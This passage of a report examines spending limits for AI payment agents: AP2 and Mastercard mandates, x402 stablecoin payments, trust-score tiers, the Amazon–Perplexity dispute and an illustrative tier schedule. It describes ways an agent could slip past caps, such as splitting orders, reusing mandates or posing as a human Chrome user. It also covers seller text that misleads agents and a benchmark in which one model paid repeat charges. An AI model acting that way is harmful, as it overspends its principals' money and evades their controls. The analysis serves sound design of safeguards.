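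### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open set of rules that shops, payment firms and agent developers can adopt. It works with existing payment methods such as cards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. The credential provider, which supplies the user's card or other payment details, does the main check on the payment mandate.

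A user who is present can approve the finished order, but one who wants the agent to buy something later signs both mandates in advance, with conditions in place of a final basket and price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent that buys two concert tickets close to the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a description of the actual purchase, which the shop and the credential provider compare with the user's conditions.

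According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the conditions can limit the size of a payment, total spending, payees, payment methods, dates and how often the agent may pay. The checkout mandate can also limit the shops and the items. It identifies items by product number, so the manager would have to list the hinges she would accept. AP2 has no built-in limit for a whole category, such as hardware, but developers can define new kinds of limit.

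Like the manager's monthly limit, a total budget works only if someone keeps a running total of the agent's spending. That is harder if the mandate allows more than one payment method, such as cards from two banks, because each bank might see only its own share of the spending unless the two could combine their totals.

The check on items has a different weakness. The shop that carries it out also profits from the sale, so a hardware shop, for example, has little reason to refuse an order to which the agent has added a set of knives. The credential provider can't catch this, because the payment mandate contains a code that refers to the order but no list of items. The signed mandate and the shop's receipt should discourage the shop, because they would show that the order broke the conditions and the buyer could use them in a dispute.

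AP2 also covers only the firms that have adopted it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a common format that agents and shops use to exchange orders. According to its *AP2 Mandates*, the mandates apply in UCP only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

### A $120 order under a $100 mandate

Suppose the manager wants a box of hinges for no more than $100. The agent drafts the two mandates, and she reviews the conditions on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code rather than a language model. If the agent has written $1,000 by mistake, she needs to catch it here, because every later check will enforce the number she signs. The screen shows $100, so she confirms with her fingerprint.

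The next day the agent finds the hinges for $105, plus $15 for delivery. The shop signs a checkout for $120. The agent signs a payment mandate for that amount and sends it to the credential provider, along with the mandate the manager signed. The provider's software checks the signatures and then compares 12,000 cents with the maximum of 10,000. The amount is over the limit, so the provider returns an error and doesn't release the payment details that the shop needs to charge the card.

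The agent can't easily get around this. If it changed the limit in the manager's mandate, her signature would no longer match. If it wrote $100 in its own mandate, the provider might accept the payment, but the shop would be $20 short. It could try to split the purchase into two $60 orders. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a one-off mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but the agent's own software has to follow this rule, so a careful credential provider would also keep a list of used mandates.

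After the rejection, the agent may look for a cheaper box. The shop or the credential provider can also refer the order to the manager. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, they do this by returning an error called "unresolved_constraint". The manager then sees the $120 order and can approve it herself, so the $100 cap sets the point above which the agent needs her approval. A shop can also ask her to confirm if it isn't sure what she wants, for example because her conditions don't name a specific product.

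### Why the check sits outside the model

If the manager only told the agent to spend no more than $100, a language model would probably obey most of the time. But it might leave delivery out of the price, or text on a seller's page might lead it to act as if she would happily pay more. The International Monetary Fund observed in an April 2026 note, which Gordon cites, that payment systems rely on predictable rules. Comparing 12,000 with 10,000 gives the same result every time, whatever the seller has written.

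Mastercard's May 2026 report, *The race for intent, consent & control*, describes a viral video in which an agent agrees to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A $10 limit in the payment check would have stopped the payment, though not the agent's agreement to it. The same limit would not have stopped the agent from buying a bad loaf for $9.

AP2 therefore requires all validation to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The requirement applies even if the shop or payment firm uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

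The check also has to run where the agent can't skip it. ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents, carries a warning about one spending-control tool that works only if the agent calls it before each payment. Unless the platform intercepts payments, an agent can ignore the tool and pay anyway. The Punjab labourer's bank account had a similar weakness, because apparently nobody enforced its limit.

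Fixed rules can also contain mistakes. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, so 10000 means $100, but one example in its documentation sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who copied that example would set a limit of about one dollar and would soon notice, because almost every purchase would fail. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because software that read 10000 as dollars would let the agent spend $10,000, and people might not notice until the agent had overspent.

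### Mastercard's limits

In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a similar format it developed with Google. It links signed statements from the card provider, the user and the agent, so that a shop or card network can check a purchase against what the user authorised. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the format supports limits on merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments.

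Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) separates conditions that a machine can enforce, such as an amount or a merchant, from descriptive details such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. If you ask for red size 9 shoes under $100, the check will stop a $120 pair but may not stop a blue pair in size 8 unless you have approved a specific product.

The format also limits how long an authorisation lasts. If the user confirms the final purchase, it lasts about 15 minutes. If the user lets the agent choose, it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, though the agent's own signature on the final purchase is valid for about five minutes. A month gives an agent time to wait for a price to fall, but it also gives a faulty agent more time to make wrong purchases. AP2 recommends the shortest period that allows the agent to finish its task, and the sample mandate in its documentation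 lasts one hour.

When the user isn't present, the shop may still want a person to approve the purchase. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that a shop can use the signed record to judge whether it needs further confirmation. A cautious shop could therefore interrupt a purchase within all of the user's limits.

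Mastercard's payment service for agents, Agent Pay, uses tokens that stand in for a card number. Mastercard can tie a token to one agent and restrict what that agent does with it. In a hypothetical example from Mastercard's May report, a restaurant group lets its agent spend less than $3,000 a week on fresh ingredients for five sites, bought from approved suppliers. A supplier offers a discounted bundle of vegetables, knives, glassware and spirits. The token approves the vegetables, blocks the alcohol and equipment, and prompts the manager to decide whether the savings justify an exception.

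This control would be useful, but someone has to see what is in the basket to apply it. Under Verifiable Intent, the card network receives the payment details and the merchant receives the item details, so the supplier that put together the bundle would probably have to check whether the agent may buy it.

A newer service, Agent Pay for Machines, is meant for software that buys services from other software. Mastercard announced it on 10 June 2026, according to Particle.news' *Mastercard Launches Agent Pay for Machines To Enable AI Agent Payments*. Mastercard's *Powering machine commerce with trust* gives the example of a coffee shop owner who asks an agent to build the shop's web pages. The agent proposes a plan with a budget, and the owner approves a spending limit. A smart contract, a program that runs on a shared digital ledger, records the authorisation. The agent then pays for photographs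 and web hosting with signed vouchers, which the sellers collect and submit for payment later.

According to Mastercard's launch announcement, software enforces the limits. Mastercard also guarantees settlement, so sellers can count on being paid. The guarantee is less useful to the buyer, in this case the coffee shop, if it receives the wrong photographs.

### Visa, OpenAI and stablecoin wallets

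Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops recognise genuine agents. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* points out that AP2 is broader because its mandates also record what a user authorised. A shop that recognises an agent through Visa's protocol still doesn't know whether the agent's budget is $50 or $5,000, so the limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a mandate or the buyer's invoicing software.

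In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout. Payment goes through a Stripe token. That same month, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI had scaled Instant Checkout back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few conversations ended in a sale.

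Mastercard sees the low sales as evidence that agent payments need better infrastructure for trust. That may be right, but Mastercard sells such infrastructure, and there are other possible explanations. For example, shoppers may have preferred to look at the product on the shop's own site.

With x402, the protocol for paying for data and online services, agents usually pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, typically the dollar. The protocol moves the money, while the wallet or a mandate can set a budget. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away, so the same kind of signed conditions can apply to a stablecoin payment. MetaMask's cryptocurrency wallet has a version for agents that relies on authorisations set in advance, according to The Block's *Mastercard unveils Agent Pay for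 Machines to support autonomous AI transactions*.

The bigger difference from cards is that a mistaken stablecoin payment is harder to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a payment, and the bank can sometimes recover the money from the shop. FluxA's *Securing AI Agent Payments with Intent-Based Spending Controls* notes that blockchain payments are final by design. FluxA sells spending controls, so it has a reason to stress this, but the point is sound. If an agent sends $80 in stablecoins to the wrong seller, the owner has to rely on the seller to return it. A low cap therefore matters more on a stablecoin wallet than on a card.

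| System | Who sets the limit | What it can cover | Who checks it | When a person approves | Can the buyer reverse a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | User | Amount, total, payee, shop, item, dates, frequency | Credential provider and card network for the payment; shop for the items | Before each order, or once in advance; again if a check sends the order back | Depends on the payment method; the mandates serve as evidence |
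| Verifiable Intent | User | Amount, total, payee, shop, item, frequency, expiry | Card network for the payment; shop for the items | Before each order, or once in advance | Outside the specification; the signed record serves as evidence |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Business that uses the agent | Total for a task | Mastercard's software | When setting the budget | Mastercard guarantees the seller's payment; a refund is a separate matter |
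| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Another system | Mainly recognises the agent | Firm that receives the agent's request, for identity | Depends on the other system | Depends on the payment method |
| x402 with a stablecoin wallet | Wallet's owner | Whatever the wallet or mandate supports | Wallet software, or firms that check the mandate | When setting up the authorisation | No, unless the seller agrees |

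### Standards and pilots

A shop that wanted to serve every agent might have to support several of these formats. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords, is working on common ones. On 28 April 2026, it announced a new working group on how agents prove their identity, and work on agent payments that starts from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

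People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the new group, and people from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. The payments group is developing specifications for delegating authority, proving it and carrying out the transaction. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes Google's and Mastercard's contributions as a starting point that members will evaluate and develop further. With the two largest card networks leading the work, a shared format seems fairly likely. It would standardize how a spending limit is recorded, but the user would still choose the amount, whether $100 or $100,000.

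Payment firms are also testing know-your-agent checks with real companies. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots. In the first, which is live, agents pay invoices that have already been approved. Billtrust, which serves suppliers, uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the buyer's agent, and BILL, a business payments platform, completes the payment. The approved invoice tightly limits the agent, leaving it very little to decide.

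The other pilot gives the agent more discretion. Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, uses an agent to manage its euros in an account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. The agent can ask to exchange currencies when the account needs money. Kinexys verifies the agent and checks the request against a mandate Hyundai Card has signed. An AI agent on the Kinexys side then executes the trade, passes it to a person or refuses it.

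If that second agent only acts on the result of a fixed check, the arrangement resembles AP2's. But if it also judges whether a request fits the mandate, a persuasive request could mislead it, just as a seller could mislead a shopping agent.

Hyundai Card and Kinexys have completed the first phase, which had one agent on each side. Later phases will explore one agent dealing with many. Daly reports no payment totals or error rates for either pilot. The pilots show that the parts can work together, but not how often the checks stop bad payments or block good ones.

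Blocking legitimate payments could be a problem. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments company, told Daly that a purchase from a cloud server at 3 a.m. looks like fraud to most monitoring systems, though it is normal for an agent. He expects that, until fraud systems include know-your-agent checks, agents will make only payments that a person has approved in advance. One attempt to make such checks work across companies began in September 2026. Gordon reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank to develop a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise each other's trusted agents.

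Agents still play a part in only about 0.4 percent of online purchases worldwide and 0.2 percent of their value, according to Mastercard's May report, so the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. In a survey of 26,000 people that the report cites, only 9 percent were open to letting an agent buy things independently within limits they had set. Most experience so far is therefore probably with agents that suggest a purchase and wait for a person's approval, where spending limits matter least.

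### User limits and account limits

Mexico's central bank sets the vegetable trader's deposit limit, and she can raise it only by supplying more evidence. The furniture maker sets its agent's limit itself, based on how much it wants to spend and how far it trusts the agent, and can raise that limit to $50,000 without providing any documents.

This is reasonable, since it is the furniture maker's money, but it means the two kinds of cap solve different problems. A launderer who runs his own agent can sign a mandate for $50,000, and the payment will pass every AP2 check because the agent is doing what he wants.

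His bank's controls still apply, because a payment has to satisfy both the mandate and the account behind it. If the account allows payments of up to $2,000, a mandate for $50,000 doesn't raise that limit. But the account's limit reflects what the bank knows about the customer, not what anyone knows about the agent. A purchasing agent with two years of accurate orders can have the same limit as one written last night, provided their owners sign the same mandate.

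With a cryptocurrency wallet, the account limit may also be missing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that software can already use decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run on blockchains, without opening a bank account. The only cap is then the one the wallet's owner chooses.

A user can start an agent with a low limit and raise it as the agent proves reliable. Dakota, a payment provider, now lets customers change an agent's limit by amending its mandate with one signature. Past spending still counts, so if an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left for the month. Previously, the customer had to cancel the mandate and create another, which took two rounds of signing and reset the agent's spending to zero.

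The same system can cap the amount and number of payments, for each payee and for the agent overall. This makes it harder for an agent to get around a limit by splitting a payment or spreading it over several suppliers. The caps can also block legitimate payments. Dakota warns that if someone schedules a payment without checking the remaining budget, the system may refuse it days later, when it is due, and leave the supplier unpaid.

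Dakota's amended limit is a little like the trader's move to a higher account level, but the customer decides when the agent has earned it. The furniture maker could double its agent's limit after a year of accurate orders, or on the agent's second day because the manager is tired of approving orders.

Limits may also fall as evidence accumulates. Mastercard expects that if early purchases go wrong, through an unwanted substitution or a hidden fee, users, card issuers and merchants may narrow what agents can do or add approval steps. An issuer that did this would be basing limits on an agent's record, as a tiered scheme might. But each issuer would decide for itself, so an agent restricted by one could still have a generous limit with another.

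## Should an agent with little identification be allowed to pay at all?

Regulators admit customers with few documents for two main reasons. Exclusion harms people who have mostly done nothing wrong, and it pushes their payments into cash, which is hard to monitor. The first reason doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because a purchasing agent loses nothing if a shop turns it away. Any harm falls on the person it acts for, who may have good documents. The second reason depends on whether refused agents would switch to payment methods that are harder to monitor.

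### Who would be shut out

A rule that admitted only well-identified agents would cause little difficulty for the furniture maker, which has a bank account and company papers. The vegetable trader might have more trouble. If she asked an agent on her phone to buy the cheapest onions, it could pay from her wallet, but a wholesaler that accepts agents only from fully verified customers would refuse the order. She could still buy onions herself, so the rule would harm her less than having no account would. The harm would grow if wholesalers started to deal mainly with agents. People with no ID are worse off, though many of them can't get a SIM card either, so probably few of them use agents today.

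A student who writes her own agent may have a passport but no relationship with any company that shops trust to issue credentials. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could have the same problem, because someone who runs one on a home computer is both operator and principal, and no AI company can vouch for the agent. EleutherAI, which releases models openly, has joined a court brief in favour of letting people choose their own tools for using websites.

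Other people have documents but don't want to show them. A customer might not want a shop to know who bought a book about leaving a violent partner. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EleutherAI joined, points out that Amazon's own privacy notice recommends protecting privacy by signing out before browsing. Paying privately is harder than browsing privately because a card payment carries a name.

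Most of these people, including the trader and the student, can show who they are, so a rule that accepted modest proof of the principal's identity would admit them. Only people with no ID and people who want privacy from everyone need a tier that requires no identification.

### Where refused agents would go

The most obvious alternative is x402, because it lets an agent pay a seller without having an account there. In *Who's Actually Paying*, an analysis for the blockchain monitoring firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total. Hodge then excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

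Much of that probably didn't come from agents. A simple script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same kind of record as an agent, so Hodge applied two tests. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either a listing in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining money on the looser test and 0.6 percent on the stricter one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 in total. Hodge also estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which seems to fit only the stricter test. An agent that always pays one seller the same price would fail both tests, so the true amount could be higher.

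Other estimates show a small market too. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, after excluding identified test payments and artificial trading. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. Forkast puts real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day and cites an estimate by the data firm Artemis that about half of all x402 transactions are artificial.

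These figures show that refused agents can trade elsewhere, but not that identity checks are driving them there. Fees are a more likely explanation. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) reports that card processors charge at least $0.30 plus a percentage, more than twice the value of a 14-cent payment. The two channels also sell different things. The x402 sellers that Hodge could identify offered AI services, data, financial services and speculative tokens, so an agent refused by a hardware supplier probably could not buy hinges from them.

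Oversight of these payments is weak, though better than for cash. Anyone can see them on a public ledger, which is how Hodge could count them, but the ledger doesn't show who is responsible for them. Agents' owners can register their wallets, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. Most monitoring systems are also designed for human customers. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to trigger nearly any alert based on value, but so numerous that they would trigger nearly any alert based on count.

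One stablecoin, USDC, accounts for 99.6 percent of the money. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze tokens held at a particular address, so the authorities can ask it to do so, but they first need to know which address.

### The case against an anonymous tier

The strongest objection to an anonymous tier is that behind every agent is a person or company that started it, pays for its computing power and gave it money to spend. If they already have an account with a limit, the agent can inherit that limit. The trader's agent would get her $200 cap, and if she later supplied more documents, the agent's limit would rise with hers. On this view, tiered accounts have already solved the problem of inclusion, and an anonymous tier for agents would mostly attract people who don't want to be found.

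In the International Monetary Fund's April note, Davidovic and Tourpe similarly call for "mandated verifiable identities for financial bots linked to legal entities," as quoted in Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent*.

The ease of copying agents strengthens the objection. Software that needs no sponsor can open a thousand wallets in a morning. Keeping their combined daily limit at $200 would require a cap of 20 cents per wallet, or a fiftieth of a cent if there were a million wallets. No useful cap can limit the total unless new wallets are scarce or expensive.

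This is a good argument for making identification the normal rule. There are three main replies to it.

The first objection is about privacy. If every agent acts for a verified person, somebody could assemble a record of everything that person's agents buy. Hiding the customer's name from the shop, as KYAPay does, partly solves this, but the issuer still knows the name. The buyer of the book about leaving a violent partner has to trust the issuer never to leak its records. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove the holder passed a check without revealing who the holder is. These would address much of the objection, but they could make fraudsters harder to trace.

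The second reply is about cost. Xu describes agents that might pay $0.001 for an answer from a model or $0.00001 for a database record, and argues that human oversight would cost far more than the payments themselves. That is true if a person has to approve each payment, but an identity check can happen once. If the check costs $2 and is spread over 10,000 payments, it adds $0.0002 to each, which hardly matters for a 14-cent purchase but raises the cost of a $0.001 purchase by a fifth. If an agent wants only ten 14-cent lookups from a seller it will never use again, the $2 check costs more than the $1.40 of data.

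Some small purchases need no new check on the human, even though they aren't anonymous, because the user has already authorised the spending. Incode's examples include a $4 purchase from a vending machine and printer toner bought under a $200 monthly cap. Incode, which sells identity checks, wants fresh ones for larger actions, such as a $50,000 insurance claim.

The third reply is that an agent doesn't need a sponsor. In Xu's proposal, an agent creates its own pair of cryptographic keys, starts trading at once and builds a public reputation. Other parties can attach signed records of bad behaviour to its identity. A smart contract can hold a buyer's payment until the seller proves it has done the work, so the two agents don't have to trust each other.

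This could work for a computation whose result software can check, but it works less well for hinges, because a contract on a ledger can't verify that the box contains the right ones. Reputation has a more basic weakness. Xu concedes that nobody can meaningfully fine or imprison an agent, and proposes damage to its reputation as the penalty for default. But a new agent has no reputation to lose, and an old one can abandon its keys and start again. An agent that stands to earn $50 from its reputation has little reason to protect it if cheating would bring in $500. Xu also says that machines have no goals of their own and that someone has to set goals for them, which suggests that there is usually a person to identify.

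### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity tests a different part of the inheritance argument, because Amazon may know exactly who the customer is. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Amazon says that agents must identify themselves and that shops may turn them away. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's activity as Google Chrome's, and it sued in November. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold before it took effect,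 as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

The appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed them. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

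This victory for agents is narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for them, and an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's own servers might get a different result. Shops can still enforce their terms of service as contracts. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ Labs, a data company that won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same hacking law. LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

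Amazon is now relying on contract law. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated terms they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

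Amazon says it is blocking Muse partly because the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Better identification would answer the first complaint, and an independent security test might settle the second. Neither would resolve the third, which is about how Amazon sells things. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and EFF objects to giving companies like Amazon "veto power" over how the public uses their websites.

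If Amazon's account of Comet is right, the dispute also shows that shopping agents may pose as human customers when shops refuse them. An agent that works through its user's browser and presents itself as Chrome can reach every shop that accepts human customers. The purchase looks like an ordinary one by a person to both the shop and the bank, so a cap designed for agents never applies. For everyday shopping, this is probably a bigger risk than a move to stablecoins. Developers have a strong reason to hide their agents if shops ban every agent that identifies itself. Letting declared agents spend even a small amount would give developers some reason to disclose them.

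### What an unidentified agent could buy

The safest purchases for such an agent are cheap digital services that it pays for in advance. Suppose a weather service charges two cents for a forecast. If the forecast is bad, the buyer loses two cents. The service is paid before it answers, so it has no debt to collect and little need to know who the buyer is.

Small payments could still help a launderer who controls the seller. Moving $10,000 in 14-cent purchases takes about 71,000 payments, which is impractical by hand, but software making one payment a second would finish in under twenty hours. A cap on each payment therefore does almost nothing to prevent this. Someone has to know who the seller is and monitor the total it receives. With those controls, the buyers could remain anonymous, like passengers who pay for a city bus with an unregistered card.

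The $180 hinge order falls in between. If the agent pays in advance and the payment can't be reversed, the supplier is fairly safe and needs little more than a delivery address. The furniture maker is less safe, because it may have to prove the order was its own before it can return hinges that turn out to be wrong. It therefore has its own reason to want a credential on the order.

The price of some purchases does not reflect how dangerous they are. A data broker might sell a named person's home address for a few cents, and the buyer could be a stalker. Phone numbers that receive verification codes are also cheap, and an agent could use them to open more accounts. Sellers should not supply an unidentified agent with either of these, custom DNA, or services that pass money on to someone else, at any price.

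Rented computing power is harder to classify. Most agents that buy a dollar's worth probably use it to process data, but an agent could also use it to send spam or run more copies of itself. A seller might reasonably let unidentified agents run small jobs with no internet connection, and ask for a principal's identity before allowing anything more.

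## How would a graduated scheme for agents work?

A payment firm that grades agents has to decide what evidence should raise an agent's limit. Mexico's banks use documents and do not consider a customer's good record. The most detailed proposal for agents, *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026), relies mostly on past behaviour instead. It describes a "trust authority" that scores each agent from 0 to 100 and uses the score to set its spending limit.

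The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, not an adopted standard. The IETF's record of the first version, from March 2026, lists no responsible director. The current version dates from August and expires in February 2027. Sharif also has a commercial interest, since the draft's diagram labels the trust authority "AgentPass", the name of Sharif's own software.

### Spending limits based on a score

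The trust authority rates an agent from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

- *Code attestation*: whether the agent's code matches its declared specification, according to a cryptographic check.
- *Execution success*: the share of its past payments that went through without an anomaly, a dispute or a reversal.
- *Behavioural consistency*: how closely its amounts, recipients and timing follow its usual pattern.
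- *Operational tenure*: how long it has been registered and active.
- *Anomaly history*: how few anomalies it has had, and how minor they were.

Each dimension counts for 20 percent by default. The trust authority then adjusts the total:

raw = 0.2 × (code + success + consistency + tenure + anomaly history)

score = raw + bonus − inactivity penalty

The score can't go below 0 or above 100. The bonus ranges from −30 to +30, and each successful payment adds half a point to it.

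| Level | Limit per day | Limit per payment | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| L1 | $50 | $10 | 20 |
| L2 | $500 | $100 | 40 |
| L3 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 60 |
| L4 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80 |

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent scores 100 for its code, 90 for success, 60 for consistency, 10 for tenure and 90 for anomaly history. Its raw score is 70. Twelve successful payments raise its score by 6 points to 76, so it can spend up to $1,000 at a time.

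An agent loses 2 points for trying to exceed its limit, 5 for an anomaly, 10 for failing an identity check and 20 for three or more anomalies at once. An anomaly might be a payment more than five times the agent's average, or more than ten payments in a minute. If the purchasing agent lost 20 points, it would drop to 56 and could spend only $100 at a time. It would have to stay at L2 for at least 14 days, and would need forty successful payments to earn the points back, though a one-cent payment would count as much as a $90 order.

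An agent that makes three payments within an hour, each above 85 percent of the limit, counts as "probing". It loses 15 points, and the trust authority must block it immediately. An honest agent could easily trigger this rule, for example by placing three $90 hardware orders in an hour at L2.

Some penalties are too weak. An agent that scores 90 on every dimension but gets the worst possible bonus still has 60 points, enough for $1,000 payments. Its ratings for success and consistency should fall over time, but not immediately. The draft therefore includes separate emergency powers. A developer can revoke an agent within a second, and the trust authority can freeze one agent, all of a developer's agents or every agent it covers.

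Inactive agents lose 10 points after 30 days, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90. The last penalty drops an agent to L0 only if its score was below 50, though the draft describes it as effectively a drop to L0. An agent with 90 points would fall to 60 and stay at L3. The penalty ends when the agent becomes active again, so someone who stole the key of an abandoned agent might restore its old limit by making one small payment.

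The waiting periods between levels add up to 51 days. A broader draft from June, Sharif's *ATTP* (2026), applies the same scores to any action an agent takes and requires at least 128 days to reach L4. It also requires a minimum number of successful actions at each level, and the principal has to vouch for the agent before the last promotion. A serious anomaly at L4 drops the agent to L2. *ATTP* was meant to replace the original payment draft, but Sharif then updated the payment draft in August, so it is hard to tell which waiting periods are now preferred.

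The two drafts also differ on whose agents share a total cap. The payment draft applies it to each developer, without giving an amount. If a software company ran purchasing agents for a thousand small firms, one firm's large order could use up the cap it shares with the other 999. *ATTP* applies the cap to each principal, which makes more sense for purchases.

None of the five dimensions in the payment draft measures how well anyone has identified the principal. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another early individual draft, separates identity from behaviour. It allows only agents with a verified identity to make financial transactions, and a good behaviour score does not change an agent's identity tier. However, one way to qualify as verified is to prove control of a web domain, which anyone can buy for a few dollars. A payment firm would still need better evidence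 of who owes the money.

### Evidence that an agent can do a task

Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile is a claim about a particular installation of an agent, including how independently it works, in what setting, with what permitted actions and under what controls. They don't combine their evidence into one score. A bank might claim that its agent can reliably investigate failed payments and draft corrections, with a person approving every important step. The profile would also list what the agent must not do, such as move money or write to customers.

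Each of the claim's four parts has its own rating, from asserted to independently tested, and the lowest becomes the profile's overall rating. Under Sharif's formula, an agent with unverified code and perfect marks on everything else has a raw score of 80 and can reach L4, where it can spend $50,000 at a time. The lowest-rating rule is better for payments because a good record doesn't make up for not knowing what software is running.

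A profile also has to reflect how people actually supervise the agent. If the approval records show that staff approve everything, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A firm can test its staff by occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect proposal and blocking it if they approve it.

An earlier proposal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), covers only autonomy. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. The agent consults an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can watch the agent and shut it off, but can't otherwise change what it does.

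An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, with an argument and evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent or its environment.

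The test that Feng and colleagues suggest measures how much help an agent needs. Evaluators first give the agent tasks to do alone, then add human help until it succeeds often enough. A payment firm also wants to know whether an agent that could complete a purchase alone will stop and ask when it is supposed to, which this test doesn't measure.

Some evidence suggests that testing individual models is worthwhile. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models completed 79 of the tasks and made no payment or budget errors. One model passed all 26 of the tasks designed to trick the buyer, while another passed two.

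Models from the same company also differed. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Sonnet had passed every task about staying within a budget, so a record of doing so is little evidence that an agent will notice a dishonest seller. Chen and colleagues recommend basing an agent's spending authority on its model's measured performance. They work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway used in the tests. They scored each model only once per task, with small budgets, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the difference between Opus and Sonnet on repeat charges is hard to dismiss.

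### An illustrative schedule

The illustrative schedule below combines these proposals with the account rules. No regulator or payment firm has adopted it, and a firm would have to adjust the amounts based on its own losses.

| Tier | Evidence | Caps | Permitted payees | Reversibility | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unidentified | A cryptographic key; nothing about the principal | $1 per payment, $20 per month | Identified sellers of low-risk digital services | Irreversible payments allowed | None |
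| 2. Supervised | A verified account for the principal, a signed mandate and a named operator | $200 per payment, $1,000 per month | Sellers the principal has approved | Only payments the buyer can dispute or reverse | First order from each seller; every order above $50 |
| 3. Tested | Tier 2 evidence, proof that the signer may act for the company, a passed test of the current agent, and 60 days with 50 orders and no upheld complaint | $2,000 per payment, $10,000 per month | Identified domestic sellers of goods named in the mandate | Irreversible payments only to approved sellers, up to $200 | New payees above $200; every order above $1,000 |
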